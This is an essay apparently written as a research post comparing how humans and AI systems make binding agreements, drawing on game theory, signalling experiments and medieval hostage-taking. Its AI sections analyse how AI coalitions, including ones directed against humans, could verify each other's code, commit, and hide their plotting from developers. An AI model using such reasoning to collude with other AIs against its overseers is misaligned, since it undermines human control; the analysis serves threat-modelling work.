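# Binding agreements among humans and among AI systems: how they compare and what the difference is worth to a coalition

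## What makes an agreement binding

A coalition is a group of parties with partly different aims who agree to act together, either against someone else or for a shared gain. Firms form coalitions to fix prices, officers to seize governments, and states to fight wars. Because their aims differ, a member may at some point benefit from breaking its promise, and an agreement is binding to the extent that something prevents this. Humans have used courts, hostages, dynastic marriages, reputations and mergers to bind one another, but all of these sometimes fail. AI systems might have other means, such as inspecting one another's workings or merging their goals. Would AIs that can bind themselves form stronger coalitions than humans can, and how much would that matter if the coalition targeted humans?

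Wei Dai argues in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs will probably coordinate with each other more easily and on a larger scale than humans can, for example by combining their utility functions (the numerical scores by which each ranks outcomes) into one. If so, a group of AIs with different goals could stay together where a group of humans with equally different goals would break up. Other writers dispute this claim. Even if it is true, its importance depends on how often human coalitions fail because their members could not trust one another.

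### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of the difficulty is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without first seeing the other's choice. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each cell below lists Player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
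|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Player 2 defects, Player 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Either way, defecting gains Player 1 one point and lowers the other player's payoff by two. Player 2 faces the same choice, so both defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 2. Promising beforehand to cooperate changes nothing, because the payoffs are the same when the players come to choose. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that all parties prefer to no deal fails because at least one of them would later gain by breaking it.

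Critch requires that the payoffs already include everything the players care about, such as reputation. If a court fined every defector 1.5 points, defecting would bring 1.5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and minus 0.5 against another defector. Cooperation would be the better choice in both cases, so the players would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma. Much of what humans do to make each other keep agreements changes the payoffs in this way before anyone has to choose.

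### Why a costly fight leaves a better deal unmade

Parties who quarrel usually destroy something in the process, so an agreement can leave both better off than fighting. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates this with two states dividing $100. If they agree on a split, each keeps its agreed share. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole $100, so fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20). Neither should accept less than $30, but any split that gives each state between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than war would.

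The result does not depend on those numbers. Suppose the first state would win a war with probability *w*, and fighting would cause the two states losses worth fractions *x* and *y* of the prize. War is then worth *w* − *x* to the first state and 1 − *w* − *y* to the second. Both states do better than war under any peaceful division that gives the first a share between *w* − *x* and *w* + *y*. That range is *x* + *y* wide, which is the combined loss from fighting, so it exists whenever fighting causes any loss. Fearon has to assume that there is one true probability of victory, that neither side enjoys gambling, and that the parties can divide the prize finely enough.

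When a coalition of any kind, not only an army, breaks up over the spoils, it typically loses some of them, along with whatever time and secrecy it had left. There was therefore some division that every member would have preferred to the quarrel. Why did the members not agree to it?

Fearon finds two answers convincing. The parties have private information about their own strength or intentions and reason to misstate it, or they cannot commit themselves to keep the deal. He doubts that a prize nobody can divide, such as a throne, explains much, since rivals can usually compensate the loser with money or take turns. He notes that Mafia families apparently avoided internal wars by allotting construction contracts by lottery.

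Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that war over an indivisible prize is itself a lottery, but one that destroys part of the prize. Both sides would expect to do better by holding a lottery with the same odds that destroyed nothing. They don't because the loser may refuse to accept the draw and fight anyway, much as binding arbitration is useless if the losing party can still go to court. Powell therefore counts indivisible prizes as another commitment problem. The argument seems right, and it implies that a coalition that can put only one member in charge can draw lots for the post, provided the losers will abide by the result.

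### Four causes of failure

Fearon's puzzle concerns parties who would gain from a deal. Coalitions can also fail because the parties had nothing to gain, or because willing partners didn't settle on the same plan. Of these four causes in all, the power to make breach impossible removes only the commitment problem directly.

Fearon illustrates a commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers mutual peace to an open gunfight. Each knows the other's preferences. Without a sheriff, they still cannot rely on peace. The prospect of meeting again does not help, because a gunslinger who wrongly trusts the other will be killed before they can meet again.

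A less dramatic version of this problem arises when power is shifting. Suppose one party will soon be much stronger. It would promise to be moderate later in return for being left alone now, but everybody knows it will be able to demand more later. Let *s* be the rise in that party's chance of winning and *k* the fraction of the prize that fighting destroys. According to Powell, if both sides care enough about the future, the declining party prefers to fight at once when *s*(1 − *k*) is greater than *k*. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), thinks rapid jumps in AI capability would make bargains between AIs and humans fragile for this reason. The same condition would apply to two AIs in a coalition if one were improving much faster than the other.

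The war of 1904 between Japan and Russia is a clear case of private information preventing an agreement. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at about even. The Japanese estimate was better grounded, since Japan had a far superior intelligence service and knew how much its own army had improved. If the Russians had accepted that estimate, they might have offered more. But they had no reason to believe a Japanese announcement about the quality of Japanese troops, and a convincing explanation of how Japan meant to win would have spoiled the plan. A perfectly enforceable treaty would not have helped, because the two governments never agreed on terms. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that bargaining failures of this kind come from the parties' incentives rather than from any lack of ability, so general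 progress in AI may not solve them by default.

Conflicting interests are a simpler reason for a coalition to fail. If one party can get 60 alone and another can get 50, but together they can get only 100, no division satisfies both. Real failures are harder to classify, because what looks like a conflict of interests may be a commitment problem. Powell discusses Britain and Germany in the 1930s, when Britain kept making concessions while unsure how much Hitler wanted. As British leaders became surer of his aims, they became more willing to fight, because the most they would concede would not satisfy him. Yet the war was so destructive that, by Fearon's argument, some settlement must have been better for both sides, if they could have trusted each other to stop there. Powell takes such cases as a reason to look for an underlying commitment problem.

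Finally, parties may fail to coordinate. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) mentions the choice of which side of the road to drive on. Drivers hardly care which side it is as long as everyone picks the same one, and once they have, no driver gains by deviating. Fearon thinks a few states could easily settle such matters by talking, which is plausible for governments with embassies but less so for conspirators who have to avoid being overheard. Goldstein treats one form of this problem, the lack of obvious limits that two sides could both settle on, as a commitment problem. It is better to separate coordination problems from commitment problems, because a penalty for breach doesn't help parties who would gladly follow any rule but don't know which one to follow.

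### When a party keeps its word

Some agreements need no outside enforcer. In Telser (1980), *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, a party walks away if and only if the immediate gain from doing so exceeds what it expects to gain by continuing. An agreement is self-enforcing when breach would cost each party more than it gains. Adding a penalty, and allowing for the chance that nobody notices the breach, gives a slightly more general rule. A party keeps its word if

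*B* ≤ *p*(*L* + *F*)

where *B* is the gain from breach, *p* the chance of being caught, *L* the penalty and *F* the value of the future dealings lost. The party suffers *L* and *F* only if the others catch it, which is why *p* multiplies both.

Suppose a coalition member could gain 30 by betraying the others. It has a 0.5 chance of being caught, which would bring a penalty of 20 and end future dealings worth another 20. The expected loss is 0.5 × (20 + 20) = 20, which is less than 30, so the member betrays them. Now suppose it has handed over a hostage worth 30. A hostage is anything the giver values and would lose by breaking its word, such as a nephew or a bank deposit. The penalty rises to 50, the expected loss becomes 0.5 × (50 + 20) = 35, and the member keeps its word.

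The same rule applies to the prisoner's dilemma, where breaking the agreement gains a player one point (3 instead of 2). If the players may meet again, each always sees what the other did, and a betrayed player defects in every later round, then the cheater gets 1 instead of 2 in each of those rounds. *F* is therefore the expected number of further rounds. Even with no penalty, cooperating is at least as good as cheating if the players expect at least one more round on average.

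The rule is crude, but it is good enough to sort the methods by what they change. It assumes that every party is risk-neutral and that the others will impose the penalty once they catch a cheat, even though doing so may also hurt them. It also covers only one party at a time, whereas a coalition needs the inequality to hold for every member whose defection would end it. If ten such members each have an independent 0.95 probability of keeping the agreement, the coalition survives with a probability of only about 0.6.

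### What each method changes

The table starts from the example without the hostage, where the gain from breach is 30 and the expected loss is 20. It shows the smallest change that would make the member keep its word.

| Method | Effect on the rule | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Courts and hostages | Raise *L* | A rise from 20 to 40 is enough |
| Reputation | Raises *F* | A rise from 20 to 40 is enough |
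| Monitoring | Raises *p* | A rise from 0.5 to 0.75 is enough |
| Signals | Reveal *B* | The member would still break its word, but the others can find out beforehand |
| Merging | Removes *B* | A gain of 0 is below any expected loss |
| Verifiable commitment | Removes the choice | The member cannot sell out |

Courts and hostages appear together because both penalize breach. A court imposes its penalty after the breach and needs the power to collect it, while a hostage is already in the partner's hands. Reputation works through everyone who might deal with the cheat in future, so it weakens as fewer future dealings remain. If the member in the example had no dealings left to lose, even the hostage worth 30 would not be enough, since 0.5 × 50 is only 25.

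Monitoring can deter cheating only up to a point, because a cheat's expected loss is the chance of detection multiplied by what they have at stake. A member with 20 at stake in all would still break the agreement for 30, even if detection were certain.

Signals are unusual because they need not change what anyone wants to do. Suppose two candidates for membership both face an expected loss of 20 if they cheat, but one would gain 10 by cheating and the other 30. Both will promise loyalty in the same words, but only the first will keep the promise, so the coalition cannot tell them apart by asking. Fearon recounts how the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador on 21 July 1914 that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The statement was true, but it had little effect in Berlin because German leaders knew that Russia had reason to say this whether or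 not it was true. A costly signal is an act burdensome enough that an untrustworthy party will not copy it, though a trustworthy one will still take it.

The last two rows of the table differ in kind from the others. Harsher courts or more hostages make breaking an agreement less tempting, but a large enough gain can always outweigh them. An agent that shares its partners' goal isn't tempted in the first place, and one that cannot break its promise will keep it however much it would gain by breaking it. Both the hopes and the fears about AI coalitions come from these two possibilities.

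### The three AI proposals

Transparency means that one AI can inspect another's code, weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or stated strategy to see how it will decide. A verifiable commitment is a restriction on future action that the other party can check and the committed party cannot undo. Value merging replaces several agents' goals with one compromise goal that governs their joint resources.

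The prisoner's dilemma gives a simple picture of what transparency could do. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes a version in which each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code before it acts. Critch discusses one such program, IsMeBot, which cooperates if the opposing program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. Against IsMeBot, a player gets 2 points by submitting a copy of it and at most 1 by submitting anything else, because IsMeBot then defects. The player therefore cannot get the 3 points for betrayal. When both players submit IsMeBot, neither can do better by switching, and they cooperate in a single round without a court or the prospect of future rounds. A stable outcome like this, reached by programs that read each other before acting, is called a program equilibrium. This one is brittle, because adding an irrelevant comment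 to one copy of the code makes both programs defect.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, found in prisoner's dilemma experiments that greater transparency supported more cooperation. Transparency might also reduce the problem of private information, which can cause agreements to fail even when the parties can commit. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* raises the possibility that computer systems could become much better than today's negotiators at showing each other how they work internally. But inspection alone does not make an agreement binding. Cooperation between two copies of IsMeBot depends on each player running the program that the other has read. If a player could switch programs after the inspection, the players would face the ordinary prisoner's dilemma again, so transparency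 needs to be backed by some form of verifiable commitment.

AIs may need such commitments more than humans do. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) observe that people can start and stop AI agents at will, so an agent may lack the stable reputation that makes a human promise credible. In terms of the rule, its *F* may be close to zero. They had language-model agents negotiate contracts, some of which a program carried out automatically, and found that contracts could improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieved. The agents were playing a small board game and the researchers supplied the enforcer, so the result doesn't show whether AIs could build their own.

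The power to commit also has a drawback, because a party can use it to refuse a fair bargain as well as to keep one. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AIs that can each fix in advance how they will bargain. Their commitments can be conditional. For example, an agent might resolve to demand everything if it can prove that the other would give way, and otherwise to accept no less than half. If one agent has committed to demanding 50 per cent of a resource and the other 70 per cent, bargaining ends and each follows whatever policy it chose for that case, which may be to fight. The agents can end up in conflict even though the model leaves out private information and assumes that every commitment is fully credible.

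## Telling whether a partner will keep its word

Loyal and disloyal candidates make the same promises, so a coalition has to judge them by something else. Humans can judge a candidate by what it will risk or give up to win their trust, since they cannot directly observe whether it is sincere.

### What a signal must cost

The economist Michael Spence put this idea into a formal model in 1973. In his model, employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but they can see whether the applicant has a degree. Spence assumed that education does nothing for productivity, as Quek (2020) points out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, so a degree is useful to an employer only as evidence of ability. Suppose a degree raises lifetime pay by 20, and the effort of getting one is as bad as losing 10 in pay for an able student and 30 for a less able one. Only able students will get a degree, so employers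 are right to pay graduates more. If universities relaxed their standards until the effort was only as bad as losing 15 for the less able student, everyone would get a degree and employers would learn nothing from it.

Let *c* be the cost of a signal and *v* the value of being trusted, with the subscript 1 for an honest party and 2 for a dishonest one. The signal separates them if

*c*₁ < *v*₁ and *c*₂ > *v*₂

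so that the honest party finds trust worth the price and the dishonest party does not.

This is harder to achieve in a coalition than in a job market, because a traitor usually gains more from being trusted than a loyal member does. The two candidates in the earlier example would gain 10 and 30 by cheating and expect to lose 20. If membership is worth 40 to a loyal member, the first candidate will stay loyal and get 40, while the second will cheat and expect 40 + 30 − 20 = 50. An entry fee of 45 would keep out the loyal candidate and admit the traitor, and no flat fee does the reverse. The coalition needs a test that takes over 10 more from the traitor than from the loyal candidate. Criminals rely on a difference of this kind when they make a recruit commit a crime, which an undercover police officer is not allowed to do.

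### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for a government to make its word more credible. It can sink costs by spending money it will not get back, for instance to mobilize troops. It can also tie its hands by arranging to suffer a loss only if it backs down, for instance by making a public threat that voters will punish it for abandoning.

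A party keeps its word if *B* ≤ *p*(*L* + *F*). Tying hands raises the penalty *L*, so it can make a party keep its word when it would otherwise have broken it. A sunk cost changes none of these terms, because the money is gone either way, so it can only reveal what the party already meant to do. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but this brings a greater risk of war. A promise to cooperate carries less of this risk than a threat does, provided the promise lapses if the partner cheats first.

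Quek adds two more kinds of cost. Instalment costs fall due in the future whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. Reducible costs are ones the sender incurs now but recovers, at least in part, by following through. Someone who packs their bags before threatening to move out has done some of the work of moving. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the Guantanamo base, which would have made a war less costly for the United States without improving its chances of winning. A coalition member sends this kind of signal by buying equipment useful only for the joint plan.

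### What happens when people send and receive signals

Quek compared the four in experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. They read that one country had threatened another with war over a piece of territory. The threat cost the sender 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly, and each respondent saw one kind of cost at one level. Respondents then rated how likely the sender was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were as follows:

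| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Free | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later, if it backs down | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost by following through | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High costs made a threat more credible than a free one in every case except instalments, where the difference could be due to chance. Low costs helped only when the sender could recover them, perhaps because a small cost otherwise suggests that the sender was unwilling to bear a larger one. Ratings are safer to compare within a row than between rows. A free threat should be equally credible in all four experiments, but its rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording must have affected the ratings.

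Those respondents had nothing at stake, but Quek (2013), in *Rationalist Causes of War*, reports a game played for money whose payoffs meet the separating condition. A sender threatens to fight a receiver over a prize. Half of the senders are resolved and will fight, and the other half are bluffing. If the receiver gives way, a resolved sender gains 6 (10 instead of 4) and a bluffer gains 1 (3 instead of 2). Either can attach a sunk cost of 2 to the threat. In theory, every resolved sender should pay it, no bluffer should, and receivers should give way only to threats that carry it.

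Senders behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Online, 30 per cent of resolved senders and 11 per cent of bluffers sent a costly threat, compared with 49 and 10 per cent among MIT students. Surprisingly, online receivers gave way to costly threats only slightly more often than to free ones, at 55 and 51 per cent. Among the students the figures were 71 and 56 per cent, a gap that chance could explain. Yet the signal was informative, since resolved senders had sent 82 per cent of the students' costly threats. A receiver got 6 for giving way, 2 for confronting a resolved sender and 10 for confronting a bluffer. Confronting a costly threat was therefore worth 0.82 × 2 + 0.18 × 10 = 3.44 on average, so the 29 per cent of students who did so could have expected more from giving way. They may have had too little chance to learn this, because they did not see any results until the end. *Are Costly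 Signals More Credible?* (Quek, 2016) describes the pattern as a gap between senders and receivers.

Receivers responded differently in other experiments. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, surveyed members of the Israeli parliament and found that sunk costs and tied hands both affected their judgements of resolve. In Bradley's *Real-effort and Communication* (2024), senders made promises that took different amounts of effort. Recipients trusted the laborious promises more often, but the people who made them were not significantly more trustworthy, so these recipients erred in the opposite direction from Quek's.

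Putting a high price on messages can even reduce cooperation. Aghadadashli, Kirchsteiger and Legros found in *Cheap Talk is not Cheap* that a costly message was more persuasive than a free one, but that people sent free messages more often. The second effect was larger, so players who wanted to cooperate succeeded more often when messages were free. This result depended on some players keeping promises for their own sake, which a coalition of strangers should probably not count on.

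### Building trust with small concessions

Kydd (2000) studies a signal that is less wasteful than a sunk cost, in which a party takes a risk that only a trustworthy party will accept. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out the two-round version of the model. In each round, both players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. A trustworthy player gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if only it defects, 0 if both defect and −1 if only the other defects. An untrustworthy player's payoffs are the same, except that it gets 2 if only it defects and 1 if both cooperate. The first round is a trial, with every payoff multiplied by a factor *a*. Let *t* be the probability each player initially assigns to the other being trustworthy.

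The trial works if trustworthy players cooperate in it and untrustworthy ones defect, because each player then knows before the main round whether its partner is trustworthy. An untrustworthy player who defects in the trial expects 2*at* and gets nothing later. If it pretends to be trustworthy by cooperating, it expects *a*(2*t* − 1) in the trial and 2*t* from betraying its partner in the main round. Defecting in the trial is better for it when *a* is greater than 2*t*. A trustworthy player expects *a*(3*t* − 1) + 2*t* from cooperating in the trial. If it defects, it expects only *at* and is seen as untrustworthy. It will cooperate as long as *a*(1 − 2*t*) is less than 2*t*.

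If each player thinks there is a one in three chance that the other is trustworthy, the trial must be worth between two thirds of the main round and twice as much. If they think the chance is one in ten, the trial must be worth between 20 and 25 per cent of the main round. In Kydd's theory, some range always works, however suspicious the players are. But the range becomes very narrow as trust falls, and real parties would have to find it without knowing one another's payoffs.

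Kydd applies the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. American leaders stood to gain from cooperating if his aims really differed from those of earlier Soviet leaders, and to lose if his offers were a ruse. Kydd argues that sacrifices such as the withdrawals from Afghanistan and eastern Europe settled the question, which conciliatory words had not done, because a leader who still hoped to expand would have given up much more by withdrawing. *Power, interests and trust* (Forsberg 1999) also presents the end of the Cold War as a story about growing trust.

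Whether the withdrawals worked as signals is hard to know. An overstretched but hostile Soviet Union might have made them to save money, in which case they should have reassured nobody. Altman and Quek (2024) raise a similar doubt about sunk-cost signals, arguing that states often have other reasons for such actions, such as improving their military position or paying early for a war they expect.

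Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, mostly undergraduates, who each played dozens of times for money. Risky cooperation was evidence of trustworthiness. Trustworthy players made less than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves when the trial was worth a fifth of the main round, and nearly 85 per cent when it was worth twice as much. As the theory predicts, pairs of trustworthy players did best with medium-sized trials, because untrustworthy players used small trials to pass as trustworthy, while large ones deterred even trustworthy players from cooperating.

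But even when each player had a two in three chance of being trustworthy, at most 54 per cent of trustworthy pairs cooperated in the main round, where the theory predicts that all would. When the chance was one in three, between 60 and 80 per cent of such pairs failed to cooperate, even with middling trials. Many players were too pessimistic. In one condition, a trustworthy player who cooperated at the start could expect $0.91 and one who defected $0.65, yet defections were common. If the same holds outside the laboratory, human coalitions lose many partners who would have been loyal. An AI that calculated these odds correctly would lose fewer, even if it could not read its partner's code.

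### What inspection could add

A signal shows how much the sender was willing to give up to be trusted when it sent the signal. It is weak evidence of what the sender will do if circumstances change. The loyal candidate described earlier would gain 10 by cheating but expects to lose 20. If an outsider later offers it 25 to defect, it will accept. An entry test could not have exposed it as a traitor because it was still loyal when it took the test.

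An AI that could read its partner's decision procedure might learn what offer would make the partner break the agreement, or that no offer would. It could also check how the partner would act in situations that have not yet arisen, and the partner would not have to sacrifice resources to be believed. Humans have no comparable way to check each other. Even a willing person cannot prove their loyalty with a brain scan, because nobody knows how to read loyalty from one. It is disputed whether AIs will be any better able to prove theirs.

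### Is the code on show the code that runs?

An AI that wants to be trusted can send its partner the source code of an honest program and run a different one. Being more intelligent does not obviously help the partner detect the swap, because the AI that sent the code may be just as intelligent.

Secure hardware is one possible answer. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes trusted execution environments, sealed-off areas of a processor where even the machine's own operating system cannot read or alter a running program. The chip can issue a cryptographic proof of which program is inside, so an outsider need not take the owner's word for it. Such chips are already on sale, and running a large AI model inside one of these environments on recent Nvidia processors slows it by no more than about 7 per cent. But researchers have extracted secrets from these environments by measuring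 memory timing and access patterns, among other methods. The proof also covers only the program in the sealed area, so an AI could run an honest negotiator there while something else controls its factories and bank accounts.

With joint construction, neither AI has to trust what the other supplies. The two could design a third agent together, each checking every part of it, and then hand over their resources to it. This protects well against forged code, but the handover is still risky because a partner that holds something back can exploit whichever AI transfers everything first. They could hand over a little at a time, much as in Kydd's model, although each would still have to find out whether the other had hidden assets. Both also need hardware they can trust, which human companies currently make. This is a serious weakness if the coalition is directed against humans.

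### Can anyone predict behaviour from weights?

Genuine code is of little use if the partner cannot understand it. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, explain why neural networks are hard to read in this way. A network's strategy is encoded in millions of numbers that have no individual meaning, and different sets of numbers can produce the same behaviour. Feeding one network's weights into another takes an enormous amount of computation, and it is unclear how the second network should interpret them.

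One proposal is for agents to write their strategies as ordinary source code, which a language model then reads and answers with code of its own. This worked in several simple coordination games and in a task where agents gather food together on a grid. But players in such games benefit from being understood, so the results are little evidence of whether a language model would notice a betrayal that a capable opponent had deliberately hidden. Readable code also doesn't guarantee that a partner will keep its word if the code consults an unreadable network at the decisive moment.

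By Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, no general method can decide for every possible program whether it has a given kind of behaviour, such as never betraying a partner. Lin and colleagues treat this as a reason to settle for approximate reading. But the theorem concerns all programs, and two AIs that want to trust each other can restrict themselves to programs simple enough to check. This restriction makes them less flexible, because a program simple enough to verify may handle a complicated conflict poorly.

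An AI might instead obtain a copy of its partner and test it, whereas no human can copy a recruit. Testing the copy could reveal a great deal, but it would usually miss rare triggers. If the copy would betray the AI in one situation in a million, 10,000 random tests would have only about a 1 per cent chance of finding such a situation. A copy that recognizes a test can also behave well until the test is over.

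### Showing enough without showing everything

An honest party may have good reason to refuse inspection, so a refusal does not prove bad faith. In the earlier example of two states dividing $100, each would accept $31 or more rather than fight. If only one state reveals its minimum, the other can offer exactly $31 and keep $69. Openness may also expose weaknesses that a partner could attack.

The problem resembles one that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in markets for information. A buyer wants to see the information before paying for it, but after seeing it has no need to pay. Schlegel and Sun give the example of a spy trying to sell a list of agents' names to the KGB. Their solution is a buyer that can inspect the list and commit to forgetting the names if it declines to buy, so the seller still has something to sell. They analyse this with an imaginary pill whose use the other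 players can observe, and suggest that an AI in secure hardware could do the same by verifiably deleting what it had learned.

Conditional disclosure applies the idea to bargaining. Suppose an AI says that a secret advantage entitles it to 60 per cent of the gains instead of 50. Its partner first commits to giving it 60 per cent if a check confirms the claim. The AI then submits its evidence to a sealed program, which reports yes or no and deletes everything else. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* studies agents that can make disclosure depend on the other side's commitments in this way. If the check works, the AI gets its larger share without revealing the secret, which the Japanese government could not do in 1904.

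The order of these steps matters because a partner who learns the answer before committing can use it to drive a harder bargain. Even yes-or-no answers can reveal private information if there are enough of them. Seven are enough to find a whole number between 1 and 100, such as the lowest share a party would accept. Schlegel and Sun discuss programs that run exactly once and then destroy their secrets, which would stop repeated questioning, but practical versions depend on the same imperfect hardware. The sealed program also needs a way to check the evidence. It may be able to verify a mathematical proof or a piece of software, but it cannot confirm by itself that a hidden stock of weapons exists.

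AIs plotting against humans would run a further risk by making themselves readable. A method for finding loyalty or treachery in a network's weights would be just as useful to the developers who hold those weights. The plotting AIs would be better off only if they could keep the method secret, or if using it required abilities that humans and the AIs still working for them lacked.

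## Pledging hostages, marriages and other security

A coalition that cannot tell what a candidate intends can ask for security, such as a hostage. Loyal members get their hostages back, so a hostage, unlike an entry fee, penalizes only members who break the agreement. The traitor whom no flat fee could keep out would gain 10 more by cheating than by staying loyal. If it has a 0.5 chance of being caught and losing its hostage, cheating is the worse choice when the hostage is worth more than 20 to it.

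In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) recommends studying how people made agreements when they had neither trust nor courts. The ancients exchanged hostages, drank from the same glass to show the wine was not poisoned, and exchanged spies so that each side would get reliable information. Schelling regards the nuclear balance of terror as an enormous exchange of hostages, in which neither side has to hand anyone over because each can already destroy the other's cities.

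### What makes a hostage bind

In the simplest model in Raub's *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (2009), a hostage binds the giver if the giver values it more than the gain from betrayal. This is the earlier rule applied to a case where betrayal is certain to be detected and the parties have no future dealings. The hostage need not be a person or even change hands. An employee who buys a house near a new job has pledged the cost of moving again, and compromising information can also serve as a hostage.

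The simple model implies that a party that means to keep its word should be willing to pledge anything, however valuable. Raub points out that people are unwilling to do this, and his fuller model allows for accidents, such as an employee falling ill. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the holder will treat an accident as a breach, an honest giver loses 1.5 on average by pledging a hostage worth 30, and 15 by pledging one worth 300.

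The holder of a hostage must also be willing to carry out the threat. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* retells a story from the twelfth-century English civil war. John Marshal, defending Newbury Castle against King Stephen, promised to surrender if no relief came within three days, and gave his son William as a hostage. He then used the truce to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen could not bring himself to kill William.

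Friedman thinks Stephen overestimated how much William was worth to his father. That may be right, but John could equally have loved his son and correctly judged that Stephen would not carry out the threat, since he would have behaved the same way in either case. John had reason to doubt the threat, because killing William would not have won Stephen the castle. As Friedman says, Stephen might have done better with a reputation for carrying out threats even when doing so no longer served a purpose.

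In the first example, a hostage worth 30 kept a coalition member loyal. But if there is only an even chance that the holder will carry out the threat, the hostage adds 15 to the expected penalty instead of 30. The member's expected loss from betraying the others then falls from 35 to 27.5, which is less than the gain of 30, so the member betrays them. The hostage keeps the member loyal only if the chance is at least two thirds.

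Finally, the holder must not be tempted to keep the hostage. In *Credible Commitments*, the economist Oliver Williamson (1983) illustrated this with a king under siege who must hand over one of his two daughters. As Parisi (2017) explains, the king should give the "ugly princess", because the captors are less likely to run away with her. The best hostage is worth a great deal to the giver and little to the holder. Collateral is worth about the same to both. It compensates the holder after a breach, but it also gives the holder a reason to invent one. In Friedman's example, a buyer pays a deposit on rice for later delivery, and the seller can keep the deposit while selling the rice to someone else.

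Exchanging deposits does not bind either party. If each gives the other $100, the one who breaks the agreement loses its own $100 but keeps its partner's. If they exchange children instead, the one who breaks the agreement loses a child and gains nothing of use. But children have no market value, and as Parisi notes, the holder may find it hard to tell how much such a hostage means to the giver.

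### Two captured kings

Medieval and early modern rulers gave hostages to secure agreements with very large stakes. The English captured King John II of France at Poitiers in 1356. In the Treaty of Brétigny in 1360, France agreed to give up large territories and pay three million gold crowns for his release. John went home after France paid the first part, leaving behind dozens of hostages, including two of his sons. France soon fell into arrears. In 1363 one of the sons, Louis of Anjou, left Calais, where he was living on parole, and refused to come back. John returned to captivity in London early the next year and died there within months.

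Louis was a hostage for his father John's promise, and he had his own reasons for wanting to be free. The English had relied on Louis's word to keep him in Calais, so the security for John's promise depended on a second promise. John's return is usually attributed to his sense of honour, though he may also have hoped to renegotiate the ransom. He cannot have returned to protect Louis, because Louis had already escaped. France never paid the whole ransom, and the war resumed in 1369.

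Francis I of France broke a treaty while his two eldest sons were held hostage to guarantee it. The army of the emperor Charles V had captured him at Pavia in 1525, and in the Treaty of Madrid of January 1526 he promised to surrender Burgundy. Before signing, he secretly declared that a promise made under duress would not bind him. In March he crossed the border river into France as his sons, aged eight and six, crossed into Spain as hostages. By the end of May he had rejected the treaty and joined an alliance against Charles.

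Charles kept the boys for more than four years, in increasingly harsh conditions, but he did not kill them. Killing them would have outraged other rulers and deprived him of his only security. Francis could therefore expect to get his sons back eventually, and he evidently thought Burgundy was worth the wait. Under a new treaty in 1529, he kept Burgundy and paid two million gold crowns for the boys. As collateral, they had compensated Charles for the breach but had not prevented it.

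### How holders treated their hostages

These famous cases fit the general pattern. In the Middle Ages people gave hostages to guarantee treaties, wartime promises and debts, according to Adam Kosto's *Hostages in the Middle Ages* (2012). Parties often broke these agreements, yet holders rarely executed the hostages. *Hostage Taking in Ancient and Medieval Times*, by the history blogger Beach Combing (2012), reports that Kosto found only about thirty killings, apparently among 1,500 cases, which would be 2 per cent.

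The figure somewhat understates the danger, because a holder has a reason to kill only after a breach. If a third of the agreements failed, holders killed hostages after about 6 per cent of the failures, and a hostage worth 30 would add less than 2 to the expected penalty. There were also threats besides death. Bennett and Weikert (2016), in *The State of Play*, mention hostages whom Cnut disfigured, and report another historian's suggestion that loss of status and honour was a greater threat than violence.

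Rulers seldom carried out the threat against hostages, but they kept using them partly because hostages had other uses. Bennett and Weikert describe many medieval hostageships as long-term social arrangements, which could strengthen ties between families. Holders also used hostages to display their power. After a treaty in 1209, King John of England kept two Scottish princesses at his court to show his dominance over their father. The popularity of hostages is therefore only weak evidence that they made people keep agreements.

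### Marriage as a pledge of peace

Bennett and Weikert observe that betrothals and marriages between warring families served much the same purpose as hostages. A princess at a foreign court could be punished if her father attacked. *Family ties* (2021), the American Economic Association's summary of research on royal kinship, notes that she might also act as a representative or a spy. A marriage could therefore prevent a war by giving each side better information as well as by giving her father more to lose.

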